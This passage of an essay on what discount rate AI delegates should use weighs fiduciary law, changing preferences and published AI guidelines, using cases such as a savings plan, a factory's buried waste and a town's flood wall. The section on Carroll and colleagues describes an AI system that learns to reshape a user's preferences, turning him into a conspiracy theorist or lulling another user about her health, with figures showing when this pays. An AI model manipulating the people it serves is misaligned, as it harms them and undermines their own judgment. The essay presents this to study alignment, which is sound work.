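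Benthall and Shekman give a financial reason for the extra patience. Economists use differences in discounting to help explain why some people end up much wealthier than others, and a good investment adviser may encourage clients to think further ahead. If Omar saved another $300 a month at 3% after inflation, he would have about $175,000 more after thirty years, but he would have given up $108,000 of spending, much of it while he was young. Whether he would be better off depends on how much his earlier and later years should count.

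A delegate can make Omar more patient without overruling him if his impatience rests on a mistake. Perhaps he expects to die at 65 because his father did, and a doctor's estimate would change his mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the preferences people would have with better information *informed preferences*, and treat them as a partial solution. Evidence about wellbeing could help too. If Omar learned that most retired people with his income wished they had saved more, he might revise his plans, or he might decide that he is different.

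Nobody can directly observe what people would endorse on reflection. Asking them is unreliable because, as Benthall and Shekman point out, their answers depend on how the question frames the choice. For example, a person might accept a pure time preference of 2% a year because it sounds small, but refuse to count her granddaughter's welfare sixty years from now at about 30% of her own today, which is what 2% a year implies.

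### Obedience and best interests

Lawyers disagree about how far a loyal agent should follow instructions. Benthall and Shekman distinguish an obedience model, in which the fiduciary does what the beneficiary says, from a best-interests model, in which it uses more discretion on her behalf. They prefer the second for AI because users can't specify everything that a complex system does. For example, an email provider might keep deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident.

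That example is easy to accept because the user can still delete the messages for good. A delegate can make patient choices reversible too, for example by putting Nadia's $300 into savings by default and letting her take it out. To lock the money up until she is 65, it would need much stronger evidence that she wanted this.

Another view in legal scholarship is that fiduciary duties fill gaps in a contract with the terms both sides would have agreed on if negotiating had cost nothing. This is a useful test for choosing a discount rate when none is stated. Nadia would probably have asked for help keeping to her plans, while Omar would have written his 15% rate into the contract or gone to another adviser.

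Sometimes the law replaces individual wishes with a general standard. Under the *prudent investor rule*, which many American states have adopted, a trustee manages a trust according to modern portfolio theory, a method of getting the best return for a given level of risk. She doesn't necessarily have to sell shares because a beneficiary dislikes the companies' politics. The rule makes her job clearer, but it can't set a pure time preference, so even if she knows the best available return, she still has to decide how much to pay out this year and how much to leave for later.

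### Preferences that change

A person may also change her mind about how patient to be. Suppose Nadia, at 25, tells her delegate to discount her later welfare at 5% a year, but at 60 wishes it had used 1%. Her welfare at 60 counted for 18% as much as her welfare at 25, but would have counted for 71% as much at the lower rate.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine conflicts between a person's earlier and later preferences. In their example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either refuse her current request or drop the protection she asked for earlier.

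The assistant can also influence what Alice will later want. If its training rewarded her later satisfaction, it may have learned that calming her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content, though her earlier self would have been horrified. A financial delegate might likewise find it easier to make Nadia happy about spending than to build her a good pension.

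Carroll and colleagues show how this incentive arises with a user called Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist.

1. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100.
2. It changes his preferences, and each later one scores 100.
3. If the system adds up the scores as Bob gives them, showing him conspiracy theories is the best policy over any period longer than two steps.

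If leaving Bob alone scores zero and the process never ends, influencing him scores higher only when the system's discount factor γ is above 0.5 per step. At 0.9, the discounted gain is 800. A system that is more patient about its own reward can therefore have a stronger incentive to manipulate the person it serves. Making the system less patient doesn't reliably solve this, because Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon can create other incentives for influence.

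A designer could instead hold Bob's preferences fixed as they were at the start. This protects him if he starts out sensible, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way. Nadia's delegate would still use 5% when she was 60, however much she had learned.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. They don't conclude that helping is impossible, since people help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. Their analysis suggests that if a savings plan is best by the standards of every version of Nadia that could plausibly come about, the delegate doesn't need to decide which version has authority.

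Better information can't always resolve the conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning from changes in values, where neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed. Combining the preferences of a person's earlier and later selves requires weights, and those weights determine how patient the delegate will be. For example, the restaurant assistant that Klassen and colleagues describe is scored by treating each friend at each date as a separate person and multiplying their satisfaction. If a younger and an older Nadia had 100 units of satisfaction to divide, an equal split would score 2,500 and a 70–30 split only 2,100. This seemingly neutral formula gives her two selves equal weight without anyone having asked her.

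### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems with a broad range of tasks should follow standards that suit their social roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, rather than preferences. They think the people affected should negotiate those standards.

How patient an AI delegate should be depends partly on whether its user is deciding for herself or for other people, a difference that a search for one correct rate misses. Nadia can reasonably tell a savings assistant to favour her thirties over her sixties. If she joins the town council with the same preferences, she can't reasonably tell its planning assistant to treat the town's future in the same way, because she is now deciding for other people.

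The proposal is more useful for deciding whose patience is relevant than for setting the rate itself. The people living behind the flood wall in sixty years can't negotiate today, unlike most of those who will pay for it. Someone would have to speak for these future residents, and would need a view about how much their welfare counts. Existing professional norms can also be out of date, as the British Treasury's growth figure was.

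### When other people bear the consequences

A factory owner asks an AI delegate whether to bury some waste. Burying it would save her $1 million today, but the waste would leak in sixty years and do $5 million of damage to her neighbours' property. If the delegate uses the owner's personal discount rate of 5%, it values the damage at $268,000 and recommends burying the waste.

The strongest case for equal weight is that her right to be impatient about her own life doesn't give her a right to be impatient about theirs. Ramsey, Parfit and Stern relied on the same argument from impartiality. If growth is 1.5% and η is 1, the damage under equal weight is about $2 million, and the delegate should advise against burying the waste.

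But a delegate that gave everyone equal weight in every decision would be a strange adviser. It might tell Nadia to give most of her pension to poorer people. People accept that lawyers and doctors put their own clients and patients first, within limits. So equal weight seems better as a limit on what a delegate may do to others for its principal's benefit than as a goal for everything it does.

Even as a limit, it sets only δ. With η at 2, the same calculation uses a rate of 3% and values the damage at $849,000, less than the owner would save. A delegate that cares equally about the neighbours could therefore still recommend burying the waste because the neighbours will be richer. Many people would reject this reasoning for deliberate harm. The philosopher in the survey by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues rejected it too, and wanted an η of zero for wrongful harm.

 

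The flood wall case differs from the waste case because the town doesn't cause the flood, but a council has a duty to its town that a factory owner doesn't have to her neighbours. Benthall and Shekman tell designers to identify a system's principals before making any technical choices. The residents of sixty years from now are outsiders if the council's delegate serves today's taxpayers, but they are also principals if it serves the town as a body that outlives its members.

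Fiduciary law wouldn't then require giving all beneficiaries' interests equal weight. Under the *duty of impartiality*, a fiduciary may treat beneficiaries unequally for good reasons, but not out of favouritism or self-interest. A council would probably breach this duty if it discounted later residents' interests because they can't vote, but might not if it did so because it expected them to be richer.

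### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Most users never state a discount rate, so a system's default behaviour matters a great deal. This is the best argument for choosing the default deliberately, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues make a version of it when they urge developers to control time preference explicitly. A developer can test a default, publish it and let users change it. The objection is that no town elected the developer, and one company's choice may affect thousands of towns.

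*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" and warns against technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms them in the long term. Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude should also avoid paternalism and respect users' decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks unwise, Claude can voice its concerns but should do as the user asks.

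For Nadia's savings, this comes closest to the patience she would endorse, though her instructions take precedence. The guidance on wellbeing gives no discount rate, however, and "appropriate weight" is compatible with 0.1% or 5%.

Under the constitution, Claude should also consider people who are not its principals. The examples are mostly people in a conversation, such as the other side in a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate toward them without representing their interests. The wider aim of avoiding harm to society could cover people born in 2080, but it doesn't specify how much their welfare counts.

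Claude's constitution generally favors judgment over fixed rules, but it holds that rules make most sense where errors are serious enough for predictability to be critical, or where individual judgment may not be robust. Long-term public spending fits that description well, especially since researchers have found that language models' time preferences vary with context. The constitution's reasoning therefore supports stating a discount rate for such decisions.

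OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override, and accepts that no default will suit everyone. A discount rate would fit among the defaults. OpenAI has since revised the document, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces its announcement of a reorganization on 29 October 2026. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement mentions neither discount rates nor future generations, but it is a short summary and therefore weak evidence about the whole document. Human agency and care could also conflict for someone like Omar.

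A company between the developer and the user may set the default discount rate. The constitution says Claude should generally follow instructions from an operator, a business that builds a product on Claude, if they plausibly have a legitimate purpose. It also warns that users may not be able to see those instructions. A firm that sells planning software to towns could therefore tell the model to use a 5% rate, and the council might never find out.

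### A rate from a public authority

Governments can better explain who authorized the rate. Ministers are accountable to voters, and a single rate lets officials judge a road and a flood wall by the same standard. A recent review by Freeman and Groom defends this approach. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a statute could define the interests an AI fiduciary must serve, much as the prudent investor rule does for trustees.

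A public rate can still be wrong, and it can change. The wall passes at the 2% that American agencies used after 2023, but fails at the 3% and 7% that replaced it in 2025, where its benefits are worth $849,000 and $86,000 respectively. A public rate can also bind a council without giving Nadia any reason to discount her own old age at the Treasury's 3%, and a government that sets the rate for its own citizens doesn't speak for people abroad.

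### Five answers for the flood wall

The next table applies each basis to the wall, assuming growth of 1.5% a year. The figures for behaviour and reflection are invented because the real ones would depend on the town.

| Basis | Assumption | Rate | Value today of the damage avoided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | The town borrows at 4% after inflation | 4% | $475,000 | Don't build |
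| Endorsed on reflection | Residents settle on δ = 0.5%, η = 1 | 2% | $1.52 million | Build |
| Equal weight | δ = 0, η = 1 | 1.5% | $2.05 million | Build |
| Developer's default | The median economist's rate | 2% | $1.52 million | Build |
| Public authority | The new British schedule | 3%, then 2.5% | $982,000 | Don't build |

Small changes reverse several of these answers. Past behaviour would favour the wall if the delegate looked at the town's savings in safe bonds paying 2% instead of its borrowing. Equal weight would count against the wall if η were above about 1.8.

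The council doesn't need to decide whose patience counts when the benefit is so large or so small that all five agree. They would all reject a wall that prevented less than $2.4 million of damage and build one that prevented more than $10.5 million. They would also build the original wall if the flood were ten years away, because even at 4% the damage avoided would be worth about $3.4 million.

When the possible sources of a discount rate disagree, the delegate should first check whether the council is legally bound to use a public rate. If it is, the delegate should use that rate and point out that the result is close. If not, the council should choose a rate after hearing from residents, with somebody assigned to argue for future residents. The town's past borrowing is poor evidence of what it owes future residents. A developer's default rate is reasonable for a first draft, as long as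 the council knows it is a default.

For a personal decision such as Nadia's pension, an AI delegate should normally follow her informed instructions. Her past behaviour is useful mainly as a clue to her preferences when she has given no instructions. Equal weight is relevant when her choices would harm other people.

### Disclosing the rate

The council can't challenge the rate without knowing what it is, whatever its source. Fiduciaries often have a *duty of disclosure*, which Benthall and Shekman describe as a duty to reveal relevant facts, especially about possible conflicts of interest, so that the principal can contest a decision. Suppose the company that supplies the delegate also builds flood walls and has set the rate to 1.4%. That rate is respectable because Stern used it, but the company also profits from it, and the council should know both facts.

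OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason for publishing the company's rules, arguing that people need clear expectations about how models should behave and "what tradeoffs they embody". A discount rate is an unusually clear example of such a trade-off and can be stated in one line.

The line giving the discount rate has to be complete, though. "We used 3%" could refer to money or welfare, and to constant prices or ordinary dollars. A useful report about the wall would state that the rate is 3% in constant prices, that 0.5 points of it are pure time preference, who chose it, and how far ahead the delegate looked. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec on being clear about capabilities and limits. Having no usable flood forecast after 2060 is one such limit.

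Guidance on cost-benefit analysis often asks for results at more than one rate, as the American circular does with 3% and 7%. This shows the council whether its choice of rate matters. But whoever picks the rates can still steer the decision. The wall fails at both 3% and 7% and passes at both 1.4% and 2%, so a report that shows only one of these pairs makes the answer look clear. Giving the break-even rate of 2.7% avoids this problem, because that figure doesn't depend on which rates the delegate selects.

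Too many results can also leave people without advice. The delegate could make one recommendation using the council's chosen discount rate, then give the break-even rate and the reasonable assumptions that would reverse the recommendation.

Disclosure won't help much if nobody reads it. Benthall and Shekman note that most people don't read the contracts they agree to online, and they probably wouldn't read a discount rate in an appendix either. For a close decision like the wall, the delegate should ask the council to confirm the rate before making a recommendation. Nadia may find a percentage hard to judge, so her delegate could show her two budgets, one with more to spend now and one with a larger pension, and ask which she prefers.
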